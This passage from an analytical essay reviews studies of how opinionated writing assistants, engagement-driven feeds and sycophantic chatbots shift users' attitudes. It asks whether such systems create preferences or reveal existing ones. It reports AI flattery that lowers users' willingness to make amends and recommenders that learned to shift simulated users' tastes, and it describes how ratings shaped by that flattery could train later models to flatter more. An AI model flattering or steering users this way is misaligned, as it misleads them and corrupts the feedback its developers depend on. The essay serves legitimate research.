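A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that tended to suggest text in favour, and others had one that tended to suggest text against. The slant of the suggestions affected both what people wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards.

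*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. The AI's suggestions had more influence when they appeared as people typed than when people read them as ordinary text, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce that influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the people who got suggestions, including those who accepted none, ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of them thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Both sets of experiments measured attitudes just after the writing task, so they don't show whether the shift lasts.

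When assistants that produce text on opposite sides of an issue move people's views in opposite directions, we can rule out one kind of revelation, in which writing about a subject brings out a view that most people already share. But each assistant might have brought out hidden views in different people. Text in favour of social media could have encouraged people who already had a hidden liking for it without affecting those with a hidden dislike, and text against it could have done the reverse. People's views would then move, on average, towards the side their assistant supported, even though nobody had acquired a new preference.

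The share of people who move could help distinguish creating preferences from revealing them. Suppose one assistant moves 70 out of 100 people toward its view, and an assistant with the opposite view moves 70 out of 100 similar people the other way. Then at least 40 out of 100 would have moved whichever way their assistant favored, and it would be odd to say that each of those 40 had one settled view that was hidden until then. We can't tell whether this happened from an average shift of half a point, since a few people moving a long way could produce the same average.

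*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence might work. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the assistant's ideas. Query theory would predict an effect on their opinions, because the assistant supplies the first thoughts. It would also explain why people who rejected every suggestion still changed their opinions, since they had to consider each one before rejecting it. If this explanation is right, the assistant may only have changed which reasons came to mind first.

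### Feeds, in simulations and in the field

Before chatbots, researchers worried mainly about recommender systems. In 2022 Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A recommender that planned ahead to maximise engagement learned to shift those tastes, and a penalty for unusual shifts reduced the problem. Because the researchers had programmed the users' tastes to change, the study showed what can happen when a system has an incentive to influence people whose tastes shift easily, but it didn't measure how easily real people's tastes shift.

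Field experiments have since had mixed results. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for random groups of Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023 with about 5,000 American users, however, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on several current issues in a conservative direction, although it didn't change which party they identified with. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

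This asymmetry may explain why removing the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram seemed to have no effect. It also shows that an effect can outlast its cause without any lasting change in what people fundamentally want, because someone who still sees the same activists every day is still getting much of the treatment.

### Flattery that people rate highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that did not flatter them. On seven-point scales, those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.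 They also trusted the chatbot more and, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, rated its replies about half a point higher.

This shows that the two groups differed straight after one conversation, but not which group changed. The flattering chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise, or the other one may have made them more willing. The reason for the difference is also unclear. A man who feels less guilty may finally admit that he never wanted to apologise, which would be revelation. He may have stopped caring about the friendship. Or he may still want to apologise when he is in the wrong, but now believe that he wasn't. Since people's sense of being in the right changed more than their willingness to make amends, a change in belief could account for the whole result.

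Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Those who used a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a flattering one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the chatbot by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered their satisfaction with their social lives from 5.70 to 5.51.

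Several other outcomes didn't detectably change, including how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The lower satisfaction could therefore be a response shift of the kind health researchers look for in patients. If a chatbot makes feeling understood effortless, people might rate the same evening with friends lower. The study doesn't show whether people's scores recovered after they stopped using the chatbot.

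Using a chatbot every day may also change how people see it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used personal information about the user and others didn't. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on the repeated conversations than on the personal information. But everyone talked to a chatbot, so the random assignment tested only the effect of personalisation. Answering the same questions five times might also have changed some of the answers.

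### How a shift enters the next model

Suppose people who have never used an assistant prefer a candid answer to a flattering one in 60 out of 100 comparisons. After a few months with an assistant that flatters them, they prefer the flattering answer in 60 out of 100. If the company collects ratings then, the standard formula for reward models gives the flattering answer a lead of about 0.4 points. The formula would give the same lead if people had always liked flattery that much. The company then trains the next model to score well, which makes it flatter more. That model's users supply the next set of ratings.

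Cheng and colleagues warn that users' positive feedback can directly amplify flattery, because developers optimise models for what users prefer in the moment. Their experiments support one part of this claim, that people rate flattering replies more highly. They didn't train a new model on those ratings or test whether months of flattery make people like it more. The nearest evidence on the last point comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants felt increasingly understood by their chatbot over three weeks, with a steeper increase when the chatbot was flattering.

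The loop may start with a preference people already have. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for three turns each, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. After such short conversations, that choice probably reflects some liking for flattery that they already had. If so, the first ratings record an existing preference, though perhaps not one people would endorse on reflection, and later ratings could mix it with whatever the assistant has added.

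*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured a loop of this kind in a task with right answers. People judged whether an array of 12 faces was more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's judgement. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Working with the AI made their own judgements more biased. The researchers could detect this because they knew which arrays were sadder, whereas a company that collects ratings of personal advice has no correct answers to check them against.

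Some methods for handling changing preferences could make the problem worse. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes one that gives people's latest choices more weight in training. That makes sense if people have been learning what they want, but if the assistant caused the change, the next model will pick up the assistant's influence sooner. A company could check for this influence by keeping a random group of users on an assistant that doesn't flatter, as Velez and colleagues kept a group on the unmodified chatbot, and comparing their ratings with those of users on the flattering assistant. The comparison would show how much the flattering assistant had changed the ratings, but not whether it had created a taste for flattery or revealed an existing one.

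### Persistence, reversal and earlier goals

How long a shift lasts is not enough to tell whether the system revealed a preference or created it. A created preference can last, and a lasting shift can also depend on something outside the person, like the list of accounts that X users kept following. The effect that remained a month after a political conversation is good evidence that the conversation did more than make people briefly agreeable, but it is consistent with either creation or revelation.

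Evidence that a change reverses when the treatment stops is no more decisive, as the case of the man who loved Johnny Cash showed. If people's satisfaction with their friends fell while they used a flattering chatbot and recovered a month after they gave it up, that would suggest the chatbot had caused the drop, but it wouldn't show how.

Agreement with earlier goals is more informative, for the same reason that the economics student's September diary is. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support they would value in a conversation about a personal problem. Some were asked about talking to someone close to them and others about talking to an AI system, and the first group rated emotional support as much more important. If someone who gave emotional support from an AI system a low rating in January depends on a chatbot for comfort by March, the chatbot probably did not reveal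 a preference she had already recognised. She may still have needed comfort without expecting a machine to provide it.

What people write down beforehand can also mislead in the other direction. A man might write that he wants to make up with his brother, then no longer want to after talking to a flattering chatbot. His note would be evidence that the chatbot took away something he cared about. But if he wrote it because he thought a good brother should, the chatbot may have removed a sense of duty that was hiding what he wanted.
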